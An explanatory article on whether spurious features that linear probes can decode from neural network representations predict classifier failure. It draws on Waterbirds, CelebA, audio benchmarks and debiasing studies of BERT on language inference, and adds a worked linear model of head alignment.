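# Whether decodable spurious features in model representations predict classifier failure

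## What is a decodable spurious feature, and when has it made a classifier fail?

A neural network classifier learns from labelled examples to sort inputs into categories. Those examples often share an attribute that is correlated with the label but doesn't determine it, which researchers call a spurious feature, or a shortcut. A core feature determines the label wherever people use the classifier. The network turns each input into a long list of numbers before it produces an answer. A spurious feature is decodable if a simple statistical test can recover it from those numbers, but this does not show that the feature makes the classifier fail.

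The standard example is Waterbirds, an image dataset that Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues built for *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019). They pasted photographed birds onto backgrounds of water (ocean or a natural lake) or land (bamboo or broadleaf forest). The task is to label each bird as a waterbird (seabirds and waterfowl) or a landbird (all other species), so the bird is the core feature and the background is the spurious one. In the training images, 95% of the waterbirds appear over water and 95% of the landbirds over land. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land.

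In 2019 Sagawa and colleagues trained a network on these images in the ordinary way, by minimising the average error. It classified every training image correctly, including the 56 exceptions. On new images its average accuracy was 97.3%, but its accuracy on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background was 60.0%. Later networks did better but did not close the gap. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, measured 74.9% on the worst combination after ordinary training.

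*Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) explains how a network can fit its training data perfectly and still rely on the background. The background is enough to fit most of the images confidently. The error on those images is then close to zero, so they do little further to train the network to use the core feature, the bird itself. The network then memorises the few remaining images, which doesn't help it classify new waterbirds in forests.

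The field still has no unified formal definition of a shortcut feature, according to *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026). In *Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2024) define a spurious correlation as one in which the same attribute occurs with more than one class, so a rule that predicts the label from the attribute alone must get some examples wrong. Waterbirds fits this definition well, since water appears behind both waterbirds and landbirds.

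### Representation, head and probe

A network's representation of an input at a given layer is the vector *h* of numbers it computes there. The head is the final layer, usually linear, that turns the last representation into a prediction. For two classes, a linear head computes a score *w·h + b*, where *w* is a vector of learned weights and *b* is a constant, and predicts "waterbird" if the score is positive.

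A linear probe for the background is a score of the same form, *v·h + c*, fitted to predict the background instead of the bird. A researcher freezes the network, runs labelled images through it, stores their representations and fits the probe to them by logistic regression. The decodability of the background is the probe's accuracy on images that were not used in the fitting.

A probe that responded only to the bird would identify the background correctly in 95% of Waterbirds training images. To avoid this problem, Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022), in *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, fitted their probe on equal numbers of images from all four combinations of bird type and background, then scored it on the combination where its accuracy was lowest. It still identified the background with 91.4% accuracy. Across the networks they compared, all pretrained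 on other images, training on Waterbirds did not consistently make the background easier or harder to decode.

*Decodability Is Not Validity* (Klein, 2026) uses a small construction to show that even a perfectly accurate probe can respond to more than its target. Let *T* be the target attribute and *N* a nuisance attribute that may be correlated with it, each 0 or 1. One probe outputs the score *T*, and another outputs *T + αN*, where *α* lies between 0 and 1. Both probes separate the classes perfectly, because every input with *T* = 1 scores at least 1 and every input with *T* = 0 scores less than 1. But only the second probe's score changes when *N* alone changes. Klein then trained probes on two language models, using data in which target and nuisance were correlated. The rank correlation between a probe's accuracy and its sensitivity to the nuisance ranged from −0.61 to +0.38, depending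 on the task. These results concern what probes respond to and don't establish what the language models compute with the same information.

### Encoded, relied on, harmful

Discussions of shortcuts often conflate whether a spurious feature is encoded, whether the classifier relies on it, and whether it is harmful. The feature is encoded if a probe recovers it from the representation. The classifier relies on it if the output changes when only that feature changes. The feature is harmful if accuracy falls where its correlation with the label no longer holds.

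*Belief-Sim* (2026) measures reliance on a shortcut directly, in two ways. The first is the flip rate, which is the share of examples whose predicted label changes when the experimenter removes or perturbs the shortcut. The second is the average change in the probability of the original label. On one of the paper's misinformation test sets, the flip rate was 11% for a fully fine-tuned version of the language model Qwen and zero for a version with only the head tuned.

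Kirichenko and colleagues (2022) provide the clearest case of a feature that stays encoded while the classifier's reliance on it drops. They took a network trained on Waterbirds, froze everything but the head, and replaced the head with one fitted on a small set of images with equal numbers from each combination of bird type and background. Accuracy on the worst combination rose from 74.9% to 92.9%. The representation did not change, so any probe for the background would score the same before and after. Some reliance on the background probably remained. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, tested the method on medical data and concluded that it can raise worst-case accuracy and still leave the classifier susceptible to shortcuts.

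*SpurAudio* (2026) reports similar results for sound. Background noise mostly affected the length of the representation vector, while the sound to be recognised mostly affected its direction. Classifier heads that compare raw dot products relied on the background more than heads that compare angles and so ignore length.

A cue can also be present in the training data without the classifier learning to depend on it. *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts* (2026) describes classifiers trained on sounds paired with a second, irrelevant sound. For four of the pairs, including applause with laughter and birds with wind, the classifiers did better when the second sound was present. For dogs with a ticking clock, removing the clock made no significant difference.

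Classifiers often rely on a shortcut without harm because the shortcut often works. *Simple and Fast Group Robustness by Automatic Feature Reweighting* (Qiu, Potapczynski and colleagues, 2023) points out that a classifier could reach 95% accuracy on images like those in the Waterbirds training set by using the background alone. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) notes that even the statistically optimal classifier relies on the shortcut to some degree when the shortcut and core feature are correlated. The paper therefore counts only reliance beyond that optimum as bias.

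A classifier can even rely on the background and get the conflicting images right. Kirichenko and colleagues found that the scores on Waterbirds are close to a sum, the score for the background alone plus the score for the bird alone. Suppose that a gull contributes +2, water +1.5 and forest −1.5. The gull then scores 3.5 over water and 0.5 in a forest, which is a large change in output and the right label both times. A less typical waterbird that contributes only +1 scores −0.5 in the forest, and the classifier calls it a landbird. (The numbers are invented.)

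A shortcut can add to the core feature on one test and displace it on another. *Suppressing the Shortcut Hidden Behind the Gains of VideoLLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes a video question-answering model that learned regularities between questions and answers during fine-tuning. On the SSv2 benchmark, the model still gained more from the video than it had before fine-tuning. On Perception Test, this shortcut displaced much of what the model had previously gained from the video. Its accuracy from the text alone rose by 17.0 points, but its overall accuracy only matched that of the original model.

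A well-known failure outside the laboratory involves chest X-rays. Izmailov and colleagues describe a collection in which many of the patients with a collapsed lung already have a chest drain, which is the treatment. Networks trained on the collection used the drain as a shortcut and did much worse on images without one. Diagnosis is presumably most useful for patients who have not yet been treated. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) reports a recent laboratory case in which a planted signal agreed with the right answer during training and then stopped predicting it. Models that write out their reasoning step by step often still gave the answer that the signal indicated.

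A network's accuracy may be low where the correlation breaks because it relies on the shortcut, because it has lost the core feature, or both. On Waterbirds, the network had mostly kept the core feature. In 2022, Izmailov and colleagues compared ordinary training with group DRO, which minimises the error on the worst combination of bird type and background. Worst-case accuracy was 68.8% with ordinary training and 90.6% with group DRO. After both networks received new heads, it was 91.1% and 90% respectively, so the ordinary network had already represented the birds about as well as the group DRO network. *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* (2025) finds that both processes matter elsewhere, with early layers contributing mostly to encoding the spurious feature and deep layers mostly to forgetting the core one.

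### Measuring the failure

Conflicting examples are inputs whose spurious feature points to the wrong label, such as a waterbird in a forest. Each combination of label and spurious feature is a group, and Waterbirds has four. Worst-group accuracy is the lowest accuracy of any group. The robustness gap is accuracy on data where the spurious feature predicts the label minus accuracy on data where the feature is absent, balanced across labels, or reversed in its correlation with the label.

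The table gives these for two classifiers. The training counts are the real ones listed by Izmailov and colleagues. The accuracies of the "typical" classifier are invented, though close to what ordinary training gave in 2019. The other classifier responds only to the background.

| | Training images | Typical classifier | Background-only classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 99% | 100% |
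| Landbird on water (conflicting) | 184 | 80% | 0% |
| Waterbird on land (conflicting) | 56 | 60% | 0% |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 96% | 100% |
| Average, weighted as in training | | 97.2% | 95.0% |
| Average, groups weighted equally | | 83.8% | 50% |
| Worst-group accuracy | | 60% | 0% |
| Robustness gap, balanced test | | 13.8 points | 50 points |
| Robustness gap, reversed test | | 27.5 points | 100 points |

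The typical classifier's accuracy where the shortcut works is 97.5%, the mean of 99% and 96%. Subtracting the equal-weight average from this gives the balanced gap, and subtracting the mean of the two conflicting groups, 70%, gives the reversed gap. The two classifiers' weighted averages are barely two points apart, although one of the classifiers has no information about birds.

Real classifiers show the same spread. *Distributionally Robust Post-hoc Classifiers under Prior Shifts* (2023) reports that a classifier trained in the ordinary way on Waterbirds had an accuracy of 98.1% with the groups weighted as in training, 88.1% with equal weights and 70.7% in the worst group. Worst-group accuracy can also miss failures, because it depends on what the groups contain. When *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) changed the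 mix of species within the smallest Waterbirds group, most existing methods lost a good deal of worst-group accuracy.

The kind of test set matters as much as the metric. An absent-cue test removes the spurious feature. In 2022, Kirichenko and colleagues put the birds on plain grey backgrounds, and a network with 73.8% worst-group accuracy on the usual images reached 93.7%. When they trained with no conflicting examples, accuracy rose from 38.4% on the usual images to 94% on grey. Those networks could tell the birds apart, but the backgrounds in the usual images were overriding the birds. Removing the feature can also leave a cue, however. In another of their experiments, the shortcut was a handwritten 0 or 1 in the top half of each image, and they blacked out that half. A black patch resembles a 1 more than a 0 because a 1 has fewer white pixels.

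In a balanced test set every class has the spurious feature in the same proportions, so the feature carries no information about the label. The Waterbirds test images follow this design. A reversed test set contains only examples whose spurious feature conflicts with their label. It gives the largest gaps, but good performance on it is ambiguous because, as Klein notes, a score that simply inverts the spurious feature would also rank every such example correctly.

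### Two hypotheses

The simplest conjecture is that decodability predicts failure, so that among comparable classifiers, those whose representations make the spurious feature easier to decode should have larger robustness gaps. Alternatively, failure may depend on alignment, which is the overlap between the direction in which the representation moves when only the spurious feature changes and the direction along which the classifier's output changes. In the Waterbirds head-retraining example, two classifiers with identical decodability differed by 18 points in worst-group accuracy, so decodability alone cannot determine that accuracy. It might still be a useful predictor across networks that are trained separately and not modified afterward.

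The answer matters because the direct test needs labelled conflicting examples, which are often unavailable. Sagawa and colleagues could balance their Waterbirds test set only because they made the images themselves. Qiu and colleagues add that in most real problems nobody knows the spurious features beforehand, and that labelling a large dataset for them can be too expensive. A probe also needs attribute labels, so somebody must have thought of the attribute, but it can be used before the classifier has failed. It also takes little compute. Once the representations were stored, Kirichenko and colleagues could fit a linear layer on 1.2 million images in minutes on a single graphics processor. Probes are therefore attractive for auditing a model before its failures appear, but an auditor who relied on decodability alone would have given the same warning about the Waterbirds network before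 and after its head was replaced.

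## How can a shortcut be fully decodable and do no harm?

A linear head's score changes only when the representation moves along the head's weight vector. A probe for the shortcut has its own weight vector. If the two vectors are perpendicular, the probe can identify the shortcut almost perfectly while the shortcut's value has no effect on the head's score.

### A linear model

Let the label *y* and the shortcut *s* each take the value +1 or −1. In Waterbirds, *y* would be the type of bird and *s* the type of background. Suppose that the last representation of an input is

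*h = y·a·u + s·b·v + noise*

The vectors *u* and *v* have length 1 and are at right angles to each other. The label moves the representation along *u*, the core direction, and the shortcut moves it along *v*, the shortcut direction. The numbers *a* and *b* are the strengths of the two signals. The noise is Gaussian, with variance 1 in every direction. (Earlier, *b* stood for the head's constant term. Here that constant is zero, because the two labels are equally common.)

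The probe's score for the shortcut is *v·h*. Because *u* and *v* are perpendicular, the label drops out, and the score is *s·b* plus noise of variance 1. The probe is right unless the noise pushes this score across zero, so its accuracy is Φ(*b*), where Φ(*x*) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below *x*. This accuracy does not depend on the head, which appears nowhere in the calculation.

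Let the head's weight vector *w = cos t·u + sin t·v* have length 1 and lie at an angle *t* from *u* towards *v*. Its score is *y·a·cos t + s·b·sin t* plus noise of variance 1. When the shortcut agrees with the label, the two terms have the same sign and the accuracy is Φ(*a cos t + b sin t*). On conflicting examples they have opposite signs and the accuracy is Φ(*a cos t − b sin t*). The table gives both accuracies for *a* = 2, with a strong and a weak shortcut.

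| Angle of the head | Strong shortcut (*b* = 3), agreeing | Strong shortcut, conflicting | Weak shortcut (*b* = 0.5), agreeing | Weak shortcut, conflicting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 degrees | 97.7% | 97.7% | 97.7% | 97.7% |
| 20 degrees | 99.8% | 80.3% | 98.0% | 95.6% |
| 45 degrees | over 99.9% | 24.0% | 96.1% | 85.6% |
| Probe accuracy at every angle | 99.9% | | 69.1% | |

With the strong shortcut, the probe scores 99.9% in every row, while accuracy on conflicting examples falls from 97.7% to 24.0%. The head at 20 degrees is more accurate than the harmless head wherever the shortcut works, so it would score higher on a test set that resembles the training data. Accuracy on conflicting examples falls to 50% at about 34 degrees, where *tan t = a/b*, and is worse than guessing at larger angles.

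Changing only the shortcut moves the head's score by 2*b sin t*, which is the head's reliance on the shortcut. This reliance is the product of the shortcut's strength and its alignment with the head, since *sin t* is the cosine of the angle between the head and the shortcut direction. The weak shortcut shows why both factors matter. At 45 degrees the alignment is the same as before, 0.71, but accuracy on conflicting examples is still 85.6%. Part of the loss in accuracy occurs because a head at 45 degrees receives only 71% of the core signal, so it would score 92.1% even without the shortcut.

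Whether reliance on the shortcut causes errors also depends on how strong the core signal is. If *a* is 6 instead of 2, a head at 20 degrees classifies more than 99.99% of conflicting examples correctly, although its reliance on the shortcut is unchanged. Full decodability and clear alignment can therefore occur with almost no harm.

### What turns the head towards the shortcut

In a representation with many dimensions, a head would depend little on the shortcut unless something pushed its weights toward the shortcut's direction. Two random directions in *d* dimensions typically have a cosine of about 1/√*d*, which is roughly 0.02 for the 2,048-dimensional final representation of ResNet-50, a widely used image network. With *a* = 2 and *b* = 3, an alignment of 0.02 lowers accuracy on conflicting examples by less than half a percentage point.

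Training on data where the shortcut correlates with the label moves the head's direction away from *u* and towards *v*. If the shortcut always agrees with the label, both signals are equally reliable, so the most accurate head points along *a·u + b·v*. For *a* = 2 and *b* = 3, this head is about 56 degrees from *u*, and its accuracy on conflicting examples is 8.3%. The shift is smaller when the training data includes some conflicting examples. If the shortcut agrees with the label in 95% of examples, as in Waterbirds, the head with the best average accuracy is only about 13 degrees from *u*. It scores 99.1% on average and 89.9% on conflicting examples. Real training minimises a smooth loss on a finite sample, so it may instead find a head further from *u*.

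A head that ignores the shortcut gives up some accuracy where the shortcut works. Garg, Aïvodji and colleagues (2026) calculate this loss in *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification*, using a Gaussian model with core strength *a* and spurious strength *b*. With a single head, the higher of the error rates on agreeing and conflicting examples is at least Φ(−*a*). Separate heads for the two kinds of example could each reach Φ(−√(*a*² + *b*²)). For *a* = 1 and *b* = 2, the difference is 14.6 percentage points, which they use to argue for giving easy and hard examples different heads. For *a* = 2 and *b* = 3, it is only 2.3 points, because the core signal is nearly sufficient by itself.

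### When the core and shortcut directions overlap

A network's *u* and *v* need not be perpendicular. If their cosine is 0.8, the part of *u* perpendicular to *v* has length √(1 − 0.8²) = 0.6. A head that ignores the shortcut must still be perpendicular to *v*, so it can use only this part of *u*. The core strength available to it falls from 2 to 1.2, and its accuracy on all examples falls to 88.5%. A linear probe fitted on balanced data can still identify the strong shortcut about 98% of the time.

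A head that points along the core direction *u* does much worse. The shortcut contributes 3 × 0.8 = 2.4 to its score and the label contributes only 2, so it gets just 34.5% of conflicting examples right. No other linear head does better than 88.5% on both kinds of example. The overlap between core and shortcut is a property of the representation, so a new head can limit the errors it causes but can't remove it.

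The comparison reverses with the weak shortcut. A head along *u* loses only 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 on conflicting examples and scores 94.5%, compared with 88.5% for the head that ignores the shortcut. Removing all dependence on a weak shortcut can lower accuracy more than the shortcut does, and the same loss occurs when researchers erase a shortcut from a representation.

The model simplifies a good deal. In practice, noise differs between directions, a shortcut may move different inputs differently, and researchers have to estimate *u* and *v*, often from probes that have their own errors. Researchers can still test the model's prediction that if core and shortcut overlap little, a new head on the same representation should remove most of the harm.

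### Same representation, different head

Last-layer retraining is the most direct test of this prediction. In Kirichenko and colleagues' 2022 work on Waterbirds, a new head raised worst-group accuracy from 74.9% to 92.9%, which is consistent with a representation with little overlap. In later figures that Garg and colleagues collected from other papers, the method reaches 92.1% on Waterbirds and 86.9% on CelebA. CelebA is a set of celebrity photographs where the task is to recognise blond hair and the shortcut is gender, since few of the blond people are men. Group DRO, which uses group labels to train the whole network, reaches 90.7% on Waterbirds and 89.3% on CelebA.

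Retraining only the head therefore did slightly better than retraining the whole model on Waterbirds, but 2.4 points worse on CelebA. The shortfall on CelebA could come from overlap between hair and gender in the representation, a weak hair signal, or the small number of images available for fitting the head, and worst-group accuracy can't distinguish between these explanations.

In *Identifying and Disentangling Spurious Features in Pretrained Image Representations*, Darbinyan, Harutyunyan and colleagues (2023) froze three pretrained image networks that had not been fine-tuned on Waterbirds and compared linear heads on top of them. For ResNet-50, a head fitted on the usual Waterbirds training images had a worst-group accuracy of 60.2%, while a head fitted on images with equal numbers of land and water backgrounds reached 82.9%. The balanced images came from separate parts of the test set,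 so the second figure is an estimate of what a good head could do, not the result of a practical method.

They also tried to improve the head without balanced images, by deleting the coordinates of the representation that carried the background. For each coordinate, they calculated how strongly each pixel influenced it, then compared the average influence of bird pixels and background pixels. They fitted an ordinary head on the coordinates most closely tied to the bird.

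| Worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds | ResNet-50 | RegNetY | DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary head, all coordinates | 60.2% | 83.5% | 88.5% |
| Ordinary head, selected coordinates | 67.7% (100 of 2,048) | 88.0% (350 of 7,392) | 88.6% (700 of 768) |
| Head on the part recoded to predict the bird | 78.7% | 87.4% | 93.5% |
| The same, reduced to 20 dimensions | 81.7% | 90.4% | 94.0% |
| Head fitted on balanced backgrounds | 82.9% | 94.1% | 94.6% |

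Deleting coordinates helped ResNet-50 and RegNetY somewhat but did not help DINOv2. When Darbinyan and colleagues kept only 100 of DINOv2's coordinates, worst-group accuracy fell to 79.8%. Its individual coordinates apparently mixed bird and background, so deleting one removed some of both. A random rotation of the ResNet-50 vectors confirmed that the choice of axes matters. The rotation preserves all the information in the vectors, and a linear head can still represent any classifier it could before. But selecting coordinates after the rotation gave a worst-group accuracy of 55.8%, which is worse than with no selection.

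The better method was a linear recoding that split the representation into a part that predicts the bird, a part that predicts the background and a remainder. It used training images resampled so that all four groups were equally common. A head on the bird part came close to the balanced head for ResNet-50 and DINOv2. Because the recoding is linear, a head fitted directly to the original representation could have computed the same function, but ordinary fitting on biased images produced a different one. The size of the difference may depend on the fitting procedure, since Darbinyan and colleagues note that stochastic gradient descent with early stopping can find better heads than the optimiser they used.

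The balanced heads also differ between networks, ranging from 82.9% for ResNet-50 to 94.6% for DINOv2. No choice of training images for the head closed that gap, which suggests that the core signal is weaker or more entangled in ResNet-50.

### Eleven heads on one sound encoder

More recent evidence comes from *SpurAudio*, which contains 16,378 audio clips. Each clip mixes a target sound, such as a cough or a chainsaw, with an unrelated background, such as rain or a siren, played 8 decibels quieter. In the main tasks, the classifier receives five labelled clips for each of five classes and then labels new clips. In matched tasks, the new clips of a class have the same backgrounds as its labelled clips. In mismatched tasks, the backgrounds change, and one background can occur with several classes.

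The researchers froze CLAP, a large network pretrained on sounds and their text descriptions, and fitted eleven kinds of head on top. All eleven scored between 94.8% and 97.4% on matched tasks, but between 81.2% and 95.7% on mismatched tasks. The gap between matched and mismatched scores ranged from 1.75 to 13.65 percentage points, even though every head used the same representation. Three other large encoders gave similar results. Changing the encoder while keeping the same kind of head changed the gap by at most 4.9 points, whereas the gaps for the best and worst heads on each encoder differed by at least 11.9 points.

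The comparison is less controlled than last-layer retraining because Proto-LP, the head with the smallest gap, uses information that a fixed linear head never receives. It labels all the new clips together and lets neighbouring clips influence one another's labels. Its success shows that the target sounds form distinct clusters in these encoders, but not that a single direction separates them.

No head helps much when the clusters are poor. On Wav2Vec 2.0, an encoder pretrained on speech, all eleven heads scored only 48% to 54% on matched tasks and had gaps of 9.9 to 13.1 points. Proto-LP's gap was 11.1 points.

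*SpurAudio* attributes much of the difference between heads to the length of the representation vector. In a four-layer network with ordinary training, the vectors had an average length of 81 for clips without a background and 60 for clips with one. Their direction barely changed, with cosine similarity to the average clean clip of the same class falling from 0.927 to 0.914. Fourteen other training methods produced the same pattern.

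The length of a clip's vector can affect how the clip is classified, as an example with invented numbers shows. Many heads average the vectors of the labelled clips in each class into a prototype and assign a new clip to the nearest prototype. Suppose the prototypes for coughing and sneezing have lengths 8 and 5, and a new cough has a cosine of 0.9 with the first and 0.7 with the second. If the new vector has length 8, its squared distances to the prototypes are 12.8 and 33, and the head correctly chooses coughing. If background sound shortens the vector to 5 without changing its direction, the squared distances become 17 and 15, and the head chooses sneezing. A head that compares cosines chooses coughing both times.

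Shortening the new vector causes the error only because the prototypes differ in length. If they were equally long, the same prototype would stay nearest, so the measured shortening is not enough by itself to explain the failures.

Heads that compare cosines also give mixed results. On the four-layer network, the cosine version of a standard classifier had a smaller gap than the plain version (6.0 points against 12.7), but it was less accurate on both matched tasks (65.2% against 75.8%) and mismatched ones (59.2% against 63.1%). Its gap was 11.2 points against 10.8 on ResNet-12, a deeper network, and 8.7 against 8.5 on CLAP. The paper acknowledges that the background also affects direction in deeper ResNets. The CLAP results suggest the same for large encoders, although the paper argues that length explains their gaps too.

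The researchers also swapped heads between trained networks. Putting a cosine head on a network trained with a dot-product head improved robustness the most, and the reverse swap did the most damage. That damage also occurred in matched tasks, where no background had changed, so some of it must come from a poor fit between head and representation. This makes it harder to draw conclusions about shortcuts from a single swap.

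In the benchmark, adding labelled examples widened the gap between matched and mismatched accuracy. With a prototype head on CLAP, going from one labelled clip per class to five raised matched accuracy from 89.0% to 95.3% but mismatched accuracy only from 85.2% to 87.0%, so the gap grew from 3.8 to 8.3 points. A possible explanation follows from the linear model. The background is correlated with the class in the labelled clips, so the difference between two class averages approaches *a·u + b·v* as clips accumulate. With a single clip, noise shifts the head in arbitrary directions, which lowers accuracy on both matched and mismatched tasks. Averaging over more clips removes the noise but leaves the tilt towards *v*. The gap should therefore level off once the noise is small, as it did in the experiments.

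### Weakened core features

A new head can only use core signal that the representation still contains. In the linear model, suppose that training on correlated data reduces *a* from 2 to 1 and leaves the strong shortcut and the head's angle unchanged. The probe for the shortcut still scores 99.9%, but a head at 20 degrees now classifies only 46.6% of conflicting examples correctly, down from 80.3%. Even a head at 0 degrees falls from 97.7% to 84.1%. That head is equally accurate on agreeing examples, so it has no robustness gap, and measuring only the gap would not reveal the loss.

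*On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* separates this loss from the head's contribution by retraining parts of image networks. The researchers divided each network into six blocks of layers, the last of which is the linear head. They prepared a clean version of each dataset, where the shortcut carries no information about the label, and a skewed version, where it almost always agrees with the label. For the strongest skew in Waterbirds, they replaced 127 of every 128 clean images with versions whose background matches the bird. They did the same for CIFAR-10, which has small pictures in ten classes, using a handwritten digit blended strongly into one corner as the shortcut. For CelebA, they changed which people appeared.

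All networks were then tested on clean images. A pretrained ResNet-18 fine-tuned on clean Waterbirds images misclassified 2.1% of the test images, compared with 18.2% for one fine-tuned on skewed images. This 16.1-point gap is the harm to be explained. The gap was largest for VGG-11, an older image network, on CIFAR-10, where the error rate rose from 7.2% to 52.4%.

To attribute the harm to particular blocks, the researchers trained hybrid networks. In one kind, the early blocks come from the skewed network and the later blocks learn from clean images. If this hybrid still makes more errors than the clean network, the early blocks no longer supply information that the later ones need. The paper calls this core feature forgetting. In the other kind, the early blocks come from the clean network and the later blocks learn from skewed images. If this hybrid makes fewer errors than the fully skewed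 network, the skewed early blocks must have made the later ones more likely to use the shortcut. The paper calls this effect spurious feature encoding and measures it by its contribution to the error rate, not by the accuracy of a probe.

Each hybrid trained in parallel with the network that supplied its early blocks, so its later blocks adapted gradually, as they would in normal training. Moving the boundary one block at a time gives each block's share of the total harm. These are the shares for ResNet-18 with the strongest skew:

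| | Blocks 1–3 | Block 4 | Block 5 | Head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encoding, CIFAR-10 | 39% | 46% | 16% | 0% |
| Encoding, Waterbirds | 37% | 27% | 35% | 0% |
| Encoding, CelebA | 7% | 23% | 65% | 6% |
| Forgetting, CIFAR-10 | 3% | 2% | 19% | 76% |
| Forgetting, Waterbirds | 2% | 3% | 29% | 67% |
| Forgetting, CelebA | 1% | 3% | 16% | 80% |

Encoding comes earlier than forgetting in every case, so the paper concludes that shallow layers mostly encode spurious features and deep layers mostly forget core ones. "Shallow" is relative, though, since on CelebA about 60% of the encoding takes place in the fifth block, just before the head, in all four architectures tested. This is presumably because recognising gender takes more processing than detecting a digit in a corner.

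The head accounts for 67% to 88% of the "forgetting" across the twelve combinations of dataset and architecture. This part of the harm disappears when the head alone is trained on clean images, so the representation had kept the necessary information. Only the remaining 12% to 33%, which persists even with a clean-trained head, is a loss in the representation itself. For ResNet-18 on Waterbirds, that loss is about 5 of the 16 points.

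The encoding results show that the head cannot do much harm alone either. When the whole representation came from the clean network and only the head learned from skewed images, at least 99% of the harm on Waterbirds disappeared. On CIFAR-10, a ResNet-18 with this combination misclassified 4.2% of images whose corner digit always indicated the right class, the same share as the clean network. The fully skewed network misclassified 0.3%. The clean representation evidently carried too little information about the digit for the head to use. Harm requires both a strong shortcut signal and a head that points towards it, as the product *b sin t* implies.

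This seems to conflict with the result from Darbinyan and colleagues, whose frozen ResNet-50 was never trained on biased bird images, yet a head trained on its features had only 60.2% worst-group accuracy. But the two networks were trained differently. The clean network learned from birds on random backgrounds, which strengthens the bird signal and makes the background useless for classification. General pretraining does not favour birds over their surroundings.

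No single block accounts for the harm, and blocks can interact unexpectedly. On CIFAR-10, keeping only the fourth block of a ConvNeXt network clean removed 76% of the harm, although every other block learned from skewed images. On CelebA, keeping only the fifth block of VGG-11 clean raised the error rate from 21.3% to 32.5%. The paper suggests that the clean block was badly suited to encoding the shortcut, so the surrounding blocks mixed the shortcut with core features and damaged both.

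Starting from a pretrained network limits the loss of accuracy. A ResNet-18 trained from scratch on skewed Waterbirds images had an error rate of 36.7%, compared with 7.1% when trained on clean images. About a third of that gap, or roughly 10 points, remained after the head was retrained on clean images. This was about twice the loss in the pretrained network.

These figures also qualify the earlier finding that ordinary training on Waterbirds preserves the core feature. Izmailov and colleagues (2022) based that finding on a comparison with group DRO, but both networks had learned from the same biased images, so the comparison could not reveal a loss they shared. *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* compares each network with one trained on clean images and finds a loss. A probe for the background would show neither result, because its score does not measure the strength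 of the bird signal.

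## Do classifiers that encode more of a shortcut fail more often?

Replacing the head can make a classifier more robust without changing what its representation encodes. But people usually choose between separately trained networks, and those that encode a shortcut more strongly could still fail more often. Experimental results conflict. Language models trained to resist a shortcut often encode it more strongly than models that fail because of it, but chest X-ray classifiers that encode more about a patient's age or race tend to have more unequal error rates.

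### Word overlap in language inference

Natural language inference is the task of deciding whether one sentence (the premise) entails another (the hypothesis), contradicts it or does neither. In the usual training sets, a hypothesis that only reuses words from the premise tends to be entailed, so word overlap is a shortcut. It gives the wrong answer for the premise "The doctor paid the actor" and the hypothesis "The actor paid the doctor".

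In *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible*, Mendelson and Belinkov (2021) fine-tuned the language model BERT on MNLI, a collection of about 430,000 sentence pairs. They compared ordinary fine-tuning with eight debiasing procedures, using five random seeds for each. In all eight procedures, a deliberately weak model learns the shortcut, and the main model then learns less from examples the weak model gets right.

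Debiased focal loss, for instance, multiplies the main model's loss on each example by (1 − *p*)^γ, where *p* is the probability that the weak model gives to the correct label. With γ = 2, an example with *p* = 0.9 has a weight of 0.01 and one with *p* = 0.3 has a weight of 0.49, so the main model learns mostly from examples whose labels the shortcut doesn't predict well. Product of experts combines the two models' predictions during training, so the main model has to learn what the weak model doesn't capture. Confidence regularisation trains the main model to match the predictions of a teacher model, which are made less confident on examples where the weak model does well.

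Mendelson and Belinkov then fitted a linear probe to each model's representations to predict whether every word of the hypothesis occurs in the premise. Half of the probe's examples had this full overlap. They measured robustness on HANS, a challenge set of sentence pairs, using the conflicting examples, which have full overlap but no entailment.

The probes' accuracies were close together (89% to 94% for the fine-tuned models), so Mendelson and Belinkov also measured extractability, which is how easily a probe learns an attribute. Their measure, compression, comes from a method called online coding, in which a sender who knows which pairs overlap transmits these labels to a receiver who has only the representations. Without a probe, each yes-or-no label takes one bit to send. If both have a probe that gives probability *p* to the correct label, the label takes log₂(1/*p*) bits, which is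 0.15 bits for *p* = 0.9 and 3.3 bits for *p* = 0.1.

The sender transmits the first 2% of the labels uncompressed. The sender and receiver each fit a probe to those labels and use it to code the next block, which ends at 3% of the data. They refit the probe on everything sent so far and continue in growing blocks until they reach 100%. Compression is the number of bits needed to send all the labels uncompressed, divided by the number of bits actually sent.

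Two representations can have the same final probe accuracy and very different compression. In an invented example with 1,000 labels, a good probe needs 0.15 bits per label. If 20 examples are enough to fit the good probe, the total is about 169 bits and the compression is 5.9. If the probe only guesses until it has seen 457 examples, the total is about 540 bits and the compression is 1.9. Compression can't exceed 50, because the first 2% of labels always take the full one bit each. Compression also depends on dataset size, so it is best to compare only models probed on the same data.

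The table gives results for word overlap on MNLI, with four of the eight debiasing procedures.

| Model | Compression | Probe accuracy | Accuracy on conflicting HANS pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 1.4 | 59.7% | |
| Pretrained only | 1.9 | 77.4% | |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 3.2 | 88.8% | 38.9% |
| Product of experts, small weak model trained first | 3.6 | 90.9% | 63.5% |
| Confidence regularisation | 4.6 | 92.3% | 53.2% |
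| Debiased focal loss, small weak model trained first | 4.8 | 93.6% | 75.3% |
| Debiased focal loss, small weak model trained jointly | 4.9 | 93.0% | 74.0% |

All eight debiased models encoded overlap more strongly than the ordinary model and did better on the conflicting pairs. Raising γ from 1 to 4 in debiased focal loss also raised compression. The increase was mostly specific to the shortcut, since debiased models had about the same compression as the ordinary model on nine other linguistic properties, such as tense and the number of the subject.

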